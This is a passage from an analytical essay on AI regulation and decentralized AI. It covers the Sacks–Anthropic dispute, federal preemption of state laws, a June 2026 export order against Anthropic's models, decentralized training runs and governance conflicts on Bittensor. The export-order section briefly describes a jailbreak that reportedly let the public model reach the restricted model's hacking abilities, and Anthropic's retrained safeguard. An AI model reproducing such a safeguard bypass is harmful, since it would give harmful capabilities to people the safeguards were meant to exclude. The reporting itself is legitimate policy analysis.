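The plan would have increased federal influence over AI in other ways. Agencies would buy language models only from developers who ensured their systems were objective and free from "top-down ideological bias". Officials would have to decide what counts as bias, which gives companies that want federal contracts a reason to satisfy them. Officials also planned to lead the evaluation of frontier models' national security risks.

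### Sacks against Anthropic

Sacks's best-known attack followed an essay that October by Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who had reviewed Howard's case for open access. Clark wrote that AI was "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. He wanted companies to be transparent about what they were building and to listen to people's fears.

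Sacks replied on X on 14 October that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". According to Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, he held the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging startups. Andreessen had made a similar accusation against AI chief executives in general in 2023, but Sacks directed his at a single company while helping to run federal AI policy.

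The immediate cause seems to have been SB 53, a lighter California law that Governor Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, and OpenAI said only after it passed that it could "live with it". Clark answered that Anthropic would have preferred a federal standard but that Congress moves slowly on large policy packages. He compared the law's disclosure rules to the labels on food and medicine.

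Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a fuller reply a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. Anthropic's revenue was then running at $7 billion a year, 14 times the limit. He added that tens of thousands of startups were Anthropic customers, so it would make no sense for the company to harm them.

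The exemption is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wanted to burden startups with paperwork. Amodei slightly overstated it, because smaller companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations still have some lighter duties, such as reporting serious safety incidents. Few startups could afford that much computing in 2025. Anthropic also seems unlikely to have been principally responsible for the wave of state legislation, since many of the bills dealt with matters such as deepfakes and automated hiring.

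Amodei did favour one form of central control. He wanted the government to prevent sales of American chips to China, which he argued were a greater risk to American leadership than any state law. Buterin had objected to one-sided export controls of this kind. Sacks's charge was about startups, but critics who want AI spread across the world had better grounds to object to Anthropic's position on chips.

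Some prominent investors sided with Anthropic, including Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder and early OpenAI backer, who defended it against Sacks (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Amodei stressed how much he agreed with the administration. He had praised the Action Plan, and Anthropic had a $200 million agreement with the Defense Department.

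### Overriding the states

The larger fight was over who should write the rules for AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision on 1 July. Amodei had opposed the provision because it would have blocked state action without offering a federal alternative.

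The Action Plan, published three weeks later, used federal money instead. It told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funds, and to limit the funding if those rules might make it less effective. It also said the government should not interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation", but it did not define "prudent", which left federal agencies to decide which laws qualified. Andrews, in *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, described this as another attempt to stop states from regulating AI.

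Supporters tried again that autumn to pass an override in Congress by attaching it to the annual defence bill, and failed. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. In the order, Trump also asked Sacks and the president's science adviser to draft a federal law that would override state ones, with exceptions for matters such as child safety. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the administration still needed Congress or the courts.

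Several of the largest AI companies were on the same side as their accusers in the dispute over state AI laws. In its March 2025 submission for the Action Plan, OpenAI asked for relief from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Google also asked for a federal override, and Andreessen's firm, a16z, campaigned for one. Anthropic agreed that one national standard would be better than many state laws, but unlike the others it opposed the moratorium, and it supported California's law until there was such a standard.

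The case for overriding state laws rests on the cost of complying with many different ones. If each of the 50 states imposed a separate reporting duty that cost $100,000 a year, a company would pay $5 million a year. Such costs weigh most on small companies, as Andreessen had argued about safety rules. But an exemption like California's already spares them, and the 2025 moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them.

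A federal override of state AI laws also fits badly with e/acc's theory. Verdon had praised American states for trying different COVID-19 policies and learning from the results, and he warned that central regulators suppress variety. An override suppresses variety in AI law. It could leave more companies free to build AI while giving a single government all the authority to regulate them.

### The political money

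In August 2025 supporters of a light national standard launched Leading the Future, a group of political action committees with more than $100 million in initial commitments. Its backers included a16z and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave as an individual. It followed the model of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's political fund, which a16z had also helped finance. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state law on frontier AI safety and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own political committees to support state candidates friendly to the AI industry.

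In February 2026, Anthropic backed the other side, giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and opposes overriding state laws without a strong federal replacement. Leading the Future's first commitments were at least five times as large.

These donations fit poorly with the original accusation. If safety laws protected OpenAI from startups, its president would have little reason to spend his own money alongside startup investors against politicians who write such laws. A large company may prefer no rules, or a weak federal standard it can influence, to rules that protect it. That would still be a form of capture, but through opposition to safety laws. Anthropic's donation fits the accusation better because it funded a campaign for rules, though those rules fell mostly on companies of Anthropic's size.

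### The order of 12 June 2026

Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. In June, Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Mythos 5 went to a limited group of approved users, while Fable 5, which had the same underlying abilities but more safeguards, was for the general public.

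At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He told the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). American export law treats giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Anthropic would therefore have needed a licence to share either model with an Indian engineer on a work visa in its San Francisco office, just as it would for a customer in Delhi.

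Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company that it needs a licence without first writing a general rule. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown called this use of export controls on AI models and access to them unprecedented. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

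The government's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, as Lutnick wrote in a letter seen by Reuters (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). The immediate trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting round the safeguards that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Officials said that a trusted partner had found one that gave Fable the abilities of Mythos. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, identified the partner as Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and suppliers of computing.

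Anthropic disputed how serious the discovery was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company wrote that the technique was essentially asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that it had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same, and that testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks. It argued that if the government applied this standard to every company, nobody could release a new frontier model.

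This account comes from a company with a lot of money at stake, and the government did not publish its evidence. But a published standard would have made the disagreement easier to settle. Anthropic said it supported a government power to block unsafe releases if a statute granted it and the process was transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. The table compares these conditions with what happened, relying partly on Anthropic's account.

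| Anthropic's condition | What happened in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| A process set out in a statute | Lutnick used a general export law from 2018 that Congress had not written for AI releases |
| Transparent | The letter gave no technical details, and officials described the jailbreak only verbally |
| Fair | Anthropic had about 90 minutes and no hearing beforehand |
| Clear | No published rule said how well a model must resist jailbreaks |
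| Based on technical facts | Officials relied on a partner's finding, which Anthropic said other models could match |

Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls at Lutnick's Commerce Department, told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026).

### How access came back

On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", in the words of a letter by Lutnick quoted in Fortune (2026). More than 100 American companies and federal agencies qualified. For a few days the government chose who could use one of the world's most capable models, and ordinary Americans were excluded along with foreigners.

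Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. He wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Anthropic restored access the next day. It had trained a new safeguard that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 After US Lifts Export Curbs*. Anthropic also reported that Commerce Department researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong", though it is the only public source for that finding. If the government's own testers did rate the old safeguards that highly, it is harder to see why the flaw justified an immediate worldwide withdrawal.

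Bove reported that, in return, Anthropic had committed to give federal authorities new frontier models to test before release and to assign research teams to government priorities. It also planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating jailbreaks and a shared plan for responding to them. Anthropic hoped this would become the basis for industry-wide rules.

That proposal is the best support in the episode for the accusation of regulatory capture. Three of the largest cloud companies and a leading lab would help write the standard, which could suit closed models much better than open ones. A company that keeps its weights private can respond to a jailbreak by updating its safeguards for every customer overnight, but a developer of open weights cannot. If the government made the response plan compulsory, open developers might be unable to comply, even if nobody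 intended to exclude them.

The order also affected companies that had not received it. At the White House's request, OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) described the result as an "ad hoc regulatory environment" in which nobody knew what role the government wanted in checking models before release. In effect, two leading labs now needed official approval for particular releases, although Congress had not passed a licensing law.

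### The case for Bittensor

Grayscale, a crypto asset manager that offers a Bittensor fund, called the episode a case for Bittensor, a network that pays people in its TAO token for AI work. The argument is that a government can switch off a company's model with one letter, but a network run by many people has no single recipient for one.

An official who wanted to stop a model running on hundreds of independent machines would have to find their operators, some of whom would be outside American jurisdiction. But each Bittensor subnet has an owner who writes its rules, and any owner, miner or validator in the United States has to obey American law and could receive a letter from the Commerce Department.

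Bittensor would also have replaced Fable only if someone on the network were running an equally capable model. Anthropic's customers could more easily switch to its older models or to OpenAI's within minutes, so having several rival developers already gave them some protection. People who wanted a model that no official could withdraw could download open weights and run them at home, without buying a token. American export rules generally do not cover software already published for anyone to use, so a similar order against published weights would be much harder to write. The government might still have tried to stop a developer from publishing its next model.

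A rise in TAO's price after such news would be weak evidence that people wanted to use the network. At the March 2026 price of about $345, the roughly 10 million TAO in circulation were worth about $3.5 billion. A 10% rise would have added $350 million even if no one had bought an AI service, because traders buy when they expect the price to go up. It would also have raised the value of each day's new tokens from about $1.24 million to $1.37 million, so miners would have earned more for the same work, even without more customers. Crypto prices also tend to move together, so anyone testing Grayscale's claim would first have to subtract the movement of the wider market.

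Paid use would be better evidence. If Fable's customers had moved to Bittensor, payments to its subnets should have jumped after 12 June and perhaps fallen when Fable came back on 1 July. Morpheus had already shown that a crypto-AI network can produce a great deal of output with almost no paying customers. Grayscale also has a financial interest in the argument, because it earns fees from investors in its Bittensor fund.

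According to *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026), the British government, by contrast, began assessing the risk to its economy and security of losing access to the leading American models, partly because of the June order. It also pointed to a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware and a £500 million fund for domestic AI. These investments would create another centre of AI development under another state's influence. They would make Britain less dependent on the US Commerce Secretary, but would not give British users more control over the models.

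### Who objected

Two frontier labs objected in public. Anthropic said the order did not meet its conditions for blocking a release. OpenAI, which the White House had asked to hold back a model of its own, said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". Both companies had previously called for government oversight of frontier AI, and critics had accused them of wanting it for their own benefit.

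Some objections came from Congress. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, posted on his website a letter to Lutnick dated 18 June. The *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) said the order appeared to be a significant new use of export powers that raised important questions for the wider AI industry.

The accelerationists' position was less clear. Their principles gave them an obvious reason to object, since a single official had decided who in the world could use a particular AI model. But many had supported the administration that issued the order. After Trump's election, the Zynga founder Mark Pincus had even invoked effective accelerationism by name. The order also hit Anthropic, which Sacks had singled out as the enemy of startups.

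Sacks returned to the subject in August, after leaving his White House post. On Sacks's podcast, the investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense", though Sacks noted that Amodei had not denied it himself. Sacks again accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. He argued that an AI agency, which he called a "DMV for AI" after the American offices that issue driving licences, would create long queues for model approval and handicap the United States against China. He called frontier AI "too powerful to centralize".

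Two months earlier, the government he had served had held up a model for 18 days pending approval. Kahn's report of the exchange includes no criticism of that order by Sacks or Baker. This does not prove they supported it, and neither man speaks for e/acc, but a complaint about future queues was an obvious place to mention the one that had just ended.

Amodei replied on X that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because training and running powerful models takes so much computing. He argued that open models solve only part of that problem, since people still need computing to use them. He wanted rules that would allow open weights while dealing with their particular risks, but Kahn's account gives no details of those rules.

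Kahn argued that regulating AI need not lead to monopoly, since San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. The comparison supports that point but is less helpful on cost, because a frontier AI developer, unlike a new restaurant, needs hundreds of millions of dollars of equipment to start.

### What the argument predicted

Decentralized-AI advocates had long warned that a state could take control of AI by pressuring a few companies, and this happened in June 2026. Anthropic, valued at $965 billion in its last funding round, switched off its best models within hours of receiving a letter. Buterin has warned about a world where access to AI depends on nationality, and Lutnick's order had that effect until Anthropic cut off everyone else too.

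The episode does not fit the other half of the accusation, that labs exaggerate danger to obtain rules that protect them from competitors. Anthropic had asked for the government to have a power to block releases, but the government used a different power, against Anthropic's wishes, and left the existing models of Anthropic's rivals on sale. Sacks's "DMV" did not exist. The administration that issued the order had cancelled Biden's reporting rules and fought state regulation, and it did not need a new AI law to issue the order.

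The government therefore kept control over AI companies after removing AI rules, but officials had to rely on broad national security powers, with few limits on when or how they could apply them to a model. A statute could have required written evidence, a deadline for a decision and a right of appeal. Sacks could fairly answer that a permanent agency would use its powers much more often, and that 18 days of disruption for one company is a smaller burden than routine approval for all of them. Which is worse depends on how many models the agency would cover and how long approval would take, and neither side has given figures.

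The government's fear also deserves a serious answer from people who want AI that nobody can withdraw. If Amazon had found a jailbreak that gave foreign armies a new hacking weapon, being able to stop access within hours would have been valuable. Nobody could have done that with published weights or a network designed to resist censorship. Anthropic's evidence suggests that this flaw was minor, but the next one may not be, and the company expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak.

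## What the crypto networks have trained and who controls them

In making its case for Bittensor after the June 2026 order, Grayscale assumed that machines scattered around the world can train a model worth switching to, and that nobody controls the network they belong to. Most advocates of decentralized AGI assume the same. Since 2024 several teams have trained models this way and published enough detail for outsiders to check the first assumption. The evidence on the second comes from studies of token holdings, the networks' own rules and public quarrels between the people who run them.

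### Training over ordinary internet links

A company normally trains a model in one data centre because the chips have to exchange data constantly, several times a second according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*. Home connections are far too slow for that. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts a typical home upload speed at 60 megabits per second. At that speed, training a model as large as DeepSeek's V3, with 671 billion parameters, would take about 5,000 years, because each of some 235,000 updates would take eight days to send.

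Engineers get around this by letting each participant work alone for longer and then send much less data. Covenant AI, a company that built its training platform on Bittensor, used this method to train Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), most of whom worked for the company, describe in *Covenant-72B* a cycle that repeats thousands of times.

1. Every participant starts with an identical copy of the model and trains it alone for 30 steps, which takes about 20 minutes.
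2. The participant's software works out how much each weight has changed. It divides the changes into blocks of 4,096, keeps the 64 largest in each block and rounds them coarsely.
3. It uploads the result to online storage, where a validator scores it and picks up to 20 participants' updates for that round.
4. Everyone downloads the chosen updates, averages them and applies the average, so all the copies are identical again.

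Uncompressed, each change to a model weight takes 32 bits, so a block of 4,096 changes takes 131,072. Compression keeps 64 changes per block, each needing 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, or 896 bits in all. That is 146 times smaller, and it shrinks one participant's update from about 288 gigabytes to 2. Because participants send an update only once every 30 training steps, total traffic falls by a factor of about 4,400. The exchange took around 70 seconds a round, so the chips spent 94.5% of their time training.

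The software also saves the changes it did not send and adds most of them to the next round's, so it eventually sends a small change that keeps pointing the same way.

Copies that train alone drift apart, and averaging them loses some of what they learned. Epoch AI cites tests in which going from one participant to eight hurt results as much as cutting the computing by a third. If that pattern continued, 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computing as a single data centre to get the same result.

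Strangers can also cheat, so Covenant's validator tests whether an update lowers the model's error on a small sample of text. Each participant is assigned its own text, and the validator penalizes anyone whose update helps more on random text than on the assigned text, since that suggests copying. The software also rescales the updates so that no participant can dominate the average by submitting very large changes.

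Every participant in this scheme needs enough memory for the whole model. Pluralis, an Australian-led startup, avoids that by splitting the model itself. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), the company's account of its system, describes a model cut into seven consecutive stages. Each machine holds only one stage, so a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory can help train a model too large to fit on it. The machine processes the text and passes its output to a machine holding the next stage. Normally that output would be about 671 megabits for each passage of text, which would take more than three seconds to send over a 200-megabit connection. Pluralis designed the model to pass about 51 numbers per word-piece instead of 5,120, which makes the output 100 times smaller. Several machines hold copies of each stage, and every 20 steps they average 5% of their weights, so each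 weight is averaged once every 400 steps.

A third kind of run, reinforcement learning, suits home machines even better. A model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever led to success. The attempts need little communication, so anyone can produce them and send in the results. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way for INTELLECT-2, Epoch AI reports, but it started from QwQ-32B, which Alibaba had already trained. Miahi's *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes 14 Macs in four countries generating attempts for an 8.3-billion-parameter model while a single data-centre chip trained it. The model's success rate on questions about biomedical papers rose from 29% to 63%. Runs like these improve a model that someone must already have trained.

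### What the runs produced

The table lists the main attempts to train a model from scratch. The totals in the last column use the usual rule of thumb of about six operations per parameter for each token of text, except for Pluralis-8B, where the company measured the total.

| Run | Date | Parameters | Training text | Who took part | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | Up to 14 approved participants | 6 × 10²² |
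| Consilience (Nous Research) | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants | 3 × 10²³ |
| Node0 (Pluralis) | September 2025 | 7.5 billion | 37 billion | Volunteers | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | Reported March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | At least 70, about 17 per round | 5 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B | May–June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 outside machines, about 60 at once | 3 × 10²² |
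| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13 billion | 62 billion | Volunteers, in a systems test | 5 × 10²¹ |

Covenant-72B performed best of these. Lidin and colleagues tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, where guessing scores 25%. It scored 67.1%, slightly above the 65.6% of LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres on almost twice as much text. Among models from the earlier networks, INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%, and the version of Consilience that the team tested scored 24.2%, no better than guessing.

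Meta released LLaMA-2 in July 2023, though, and Covenant-72B scored several points below it on three of the seven tests. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is loose because the models were trained on different text. The version of Covenant-72B tuned for conversation gives a better idea of the distance to the best models. It scored 67.4% on MMLU with five worked examples in the prompt, while OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4 under the same conditions in March 2023. So an open network in 2026 could match a good data-centre model from about three years earlier, but not the best one from that time.

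Pluralis has less evidence of its model's quality. Avraham and colleagues judged Pluralis-8B by its training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. The loss ended at 2.41, meaning the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 9%. A run of the same design on a dedicated cluster did slightly better. Both runs used the same compression, so the comparison measures the effect of unreliable machines but not of the compression itself. It also covered only 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. Pluralis-8B was trained on 500 billion tokens, which is little text for a model of its size. Meta used about 15 trillion for its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

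Pluralis did show that training can continue while machines join and leave. Over 40 days, outside machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Around step 40,000, many of them dropped out at once, and the loss recovered within a few thousand steps without intervention. For each unit of computing, the network processed 63% as much text as a cluster of data-centre chips would have.

### Whose machines they were

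Advocates often describe these runs as proof that AI no longer needs data centres. In Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), one of them made two claims that don't match the engineers' own accounts: that the Covenant and Pluralis runs both took place "entirely outside a corporate data center", and that Pluralis used thousands of graphics processors.

Covenant AI expected each participant to bring at least eight Nvidia B200s, data-centre chips that cost several hundred thousand dollars for a server of eight. With about 17 participants per round, the run used roughly 136 chips at a time, plus any extra that the larger participants supplied. All updates passed through storage run by one company, Cloudflare. The run spread the computing over many participants, but most of them must have owned or rented professional hardware.

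Pluralis came closer to the ideal. More than half of the outside machines had RTX 4090 or 5090 gaming cards, but the company itself supplied much of the computing. On 19 May, as outsiders were starting to join, Pluralis' *AGORA* dashboard for the run showed the company providing 92% of it. The outsiders' share grew after that, and later in the run Pluralis had 44 machines and outsiders about 60. Pluralis' machines in the first and last stages alone made up 30% of the network's computing, and if its machines in the five middle stages were just as fast, its total share was about 56%. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* also lists servers from major cloud providers among the hardware in its runs.

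Pluralis also reserved the first and last stages and the computing of averages for its own machines. Its admission server controlled who could join, assigned each participant a stage, and checked that they were running unmodified software. Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever possesses the full weights. That was true of each outside contributor, but Pluralis had machines in all seven stages and saved a copy of the model every 500 steps.

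The company wants to keep weights away from contributors so that a trained model's value stays inside the network that made it. It is developing a method that would stop anyone from extracting the weights. Contributors could then earn money from a model that nobody could download, but they could not fork it, as with the model that NEAR planned to run on sealed hardware.

The method also suits the largest companies. Google DeepMind researchers developed DiLoCo, the technique Covenant's method builds on, in which machines train locally for long stretches between exchanges of updates. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes training by communities over the internet from training by big cloud companies across several of their own sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes the second kind, in which a single developer spreads a 10-gigawatt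 training run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Such a run would decentralize the computing without changing its ownership or governance.

### Would the gap close in five years?

Epoch AI estimated at the end of 2025 that the computation used in the largest decentralized training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs. The decentralized runs were still about 1,000 times smaller. If both growth rates held, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five years.

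| End of | Decentralized runs, compared with 2025 | Frontier runs, compared with 2025 | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 2026 | 20 | 5 | 250 |
| 2027 | 400 | 25 | 63 |
| 2028 | 8,000 | 125 | 16 |
| 2029 | 160,000 | 625 | 4 |
| 2030 | 3.2 million | 3,125 | 1 |

Epoch AI's own estimate is five and a half years, which would fit a starting gap of about 2,000-fold. Either way, Epoch AI does not expect the two to meet this decade, because the figures in the second column would have to reach levels that no volunteer or token-funded network has approached.

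Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, simulated proteins on home computers. At its peak, it could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, roughly as many as GPT-4's training needed. Bitcoin's miners own around $30 billion of equipment. The same money spent on AI chips might support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations, which would still have been frontier scale in 2025. Epoch AI concluded from this that decentralized runs could grow 50 to 5,000 times larger, and that fast growth might last three to six years. If runs grow 20-fold a year, however, even a 5,000-fold increase takes less than three years, and frontier runs would still be about 20 times larger when it ends in late 2028.

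Crypto networks can also use only part of the world's spare computing. The world had the equivalent of 15.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, and the largest data centres each held under 2% of them. Much of the computing outside those data centres sits idle at times, but a network could use it only if the owners were willing to lend it and the network paid them more than they could earn by renting it to someone else. Covenant AI had to extend its training schedule because fewer participants joined than it had planned for.

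Pluralis had the opposite problem, which may be harder to solve: it was offered more machines than it could use. People on 612 internet addresses tried to join its 2026 run, but only 208 got in because the company allowed about 60 outside machines at a time. It also chose not to add its own machines to the slowest stage, because more copies of a stage would have drifted further apart and slowed the model's learning. A network with these limits will not grow 20-fold a year just because more people want to help.

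The 2026 runs have so far fallen short of the trend. Epoch AI put the largest decentralized runs of 2025 at up to 6 × 10²³ operations, so staying on trend would require a run of about 10²⁵ by the end of 2026. That is about 25 times the number of operations used to train Covenant-72B. Pluralis's latest run was much smaller than its previous one.

The networks could still be useful. Chips and training methods keep improving, so a run of a given size produces a better model each year, and Epoch AI expects decentralized models to trail the frontier by less than the gap in computing power suggests. But the people with the biggest data centres will probably build AGI first, unless it needs far less computing than today's frontier models, as Goertzel maintains.

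The Fair Observer article used the same figures to predict that distributed AI would win in the long run. Such predictions often come from people with money in the field. Fortune (2025) reported that Pluralis had raised $7.6 million from investors including Union Square Ventures and CoinFund, a crypto investment firm that also backed Prime Intellect. Epoch AI's more cautious forecast deserves more weight, both because Epoch AI does not sell tokens and because of the forecast's arithmetic.

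### Who controls Bittensor

On Bittensor, validators holding half the stake in a subnet can decide which miners get paid. Lui and Sun, who work for a competitor, examined all 64 subnets active in early 2025 and found considerable concentration in both stake and rewards. They proposed counting a wallet's stake only up to the 88th percentile, so that more holders would have to collude to control a subnet. A rich holder could get around this cap by dividing tokens among many wallets.

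Yuma, a subsidiary of the investment company Digital Currency Group, had more than $200 million staked on Bittensor, according to Disrupts' *Yuma hits $200m staked on Bittensor as AI-crypto rails draw enterprise*, which relied on the company's announcement. That would be about 6% of all TAO in circulation at the March 2026 price. Digital Currency Group is also Grayscale's parent company.

The people who can change the code matter at least as much, because the code determines how much each participant earns. In early 2026 the German crypto news site BTC-ECHO reported that an upgrade called TaoFlow had changed how new TAO was divided among subnets. The division now depended on how much capital flowed in or out of each subnet instead of on its token price, and subnets that were losing capital received nothing. Mark Basa, who runs a site that tracks subnets for investors, complained in MPost's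 *Decentralized AI In Action* of "rapid protocol changes with no warning". He thought the protocol still had too much influence over who got paid, and that people who understood the system could game it. One subnet, Chutes, was receiving just under 20% of each day's new tokens.

Bittensor's 2024 documentation gave the right to propose such changes to a "Triumvirate" of three employees of the Opentensor Foundation, which developed the network. A "Senate" of the largest validators could then accept or reject the proposals. Token holders had some influence through the validators they backed, but could not propose changes themselves. The foundation could also halt transactions on the whole blockchain, and did so in July 2024 after thieves stole about $8 million of TAO. That was probably the right decision, and it may have saved other users' money. It also shows that a government could have contacted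 an organization with the power to stop the network.

The most serious accusation came from Covenant AI, which left Bittensor soon after publishing Covenant-72B. The model had become Bittensor's best evidence that open networks can train large models. Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, spoke of "decentralization theatre" and called the network's central promise a lie, according to BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor*. He accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of holding far more control than the public believed. Dare and Steeves had co-written a paper on the scoring system that Covenant-72B used.

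Covenant AI alleged that its subnets had stopped receiving new tokens, that it had lost its moderation rights, and that somebody had devalued its infrastructure without consulting it. It also said that token sales had put pressure on it during the dispute. BTC-ECHO noted that nobody had independently confirmed these claims. Outsiders could use a public blockchain to check whether the token payments stopped, but not to find out who made that decision. CryptoPotato's *Bittensor (TAO) Collapses 20% Daily* repeated an X user's claim, also unverified, that Covenant AI had sold 37,000 TAO, worth about $10 million, as it left.

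People close to Steeves responded by proposing a new subnet ownership model that would require owners to lock up tokens. BTC-ECHO took this as a sign that the existing rules on ownership and control may have been inadequate. Locking tokens would protect investors by making it more expensive for a team to walk away. It would not protect the team from whoever controls the code, and the team might have more to lose in a dispute.

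The dispute cost the team its income from the network but did not damage the model, because Covenant AI had published the weights of Covenant-72B under a licence that lets anyone use and change them.

### The split in the Alliance

The Artificial Superintelligence Alliance split over money in October 2025, when Ocean Protocol's foundation withdrew, a little over a year after the token merger. Humayun Sheikh of Fetch.ai, the Alliance's chairman, then accused Ocean of exchanging about 661 million OCEAN for 286 million FET and moving most of the FET towards exchanges where it could be sold. He said those tokens were meant for Ocean's community. Ocean rejected the accusations.

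Whoever was right about the purpose of the tokens, one organization's side controlled about 47% of the roughly 1.41 billion OCEAN that the merger plan had allowed for. After the exchange, it held about 11% of the planned supply of the merged token. The Alliance's count of 225,000 wallets did not show that one partner could move that much on its own. Holders had voted on the merger but had no comparable vote on the exit.

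The Alliance's loose structure made it easy to leave, which is a success if decentralization means the freedom to leave. But people who bought the merged token in 2024 had been promised a joint effort to build superintelligence that no small group would control. By the end of 2025, two of the Alliance's three founding partners were in open conflict over who owned the treasury.

### Where alternatives already work

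In October 2026 the Decentralization Research Center, a policy group that promotes decentralized technology, published *Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, by Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen. They concluded that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated, but that "everywhere else, working systems exist". They also argued that AI's development need not end in concentration, and that the alternatives can be worthwhile without matching the frontier.

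The concession about chips and training is the most credible part, since it goes against what the group wants to be true and agrees with Epoch AI's figures. The other half of the sentence is harder to assess. Vance-Law and Bligen drew on 36 interviews with people who build or study the alternatives, nearly 30 working systems and standards, and three case studies written by the builders, one of them by the Ethereum Foundation. These sources can reliably show what exists, but they are poor evidence of how well the systems work or how many people would choose them, because builders of unwanted products seldom volunteer for interviews.

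Chutes, a Bittensor subnet that runs open models for customers, is a good example of a system that works. Basa told MPost that it had processed 9.1 trillion tokens for some 400,000 users. That is far more convincing than Morpheus' record. He added that very few of those users know they are on Bittensor, and that much of the money in Chutes was invested for the yield. Chutes also depends on other organizations to train the models it offers.

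Whether an alternative to frontier models has to match them depends on its purpose. A clinic that wants private software to summarize its notes can use an ordinary open model. But advocates of decentralized AGI fear the power of whoever owns the most capable system, and thousands of clinics with good private software would not reduce that power very much.

Vance-Law and Bligen also found that most of the alternatives lie outside the safety debate, which concerns a few frontier systems. The training networks stay outside it only while they are small. Covenant-72B used about a two-hundredth of the 10²⁶ operations at which SB 1047 would have applied. If decentralized runs did grow 20-fold a year, one would pass that threshold in less than two years, and officials would have to work out which participant was the developer.

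## Replies to the calls for a slowdown, 2026

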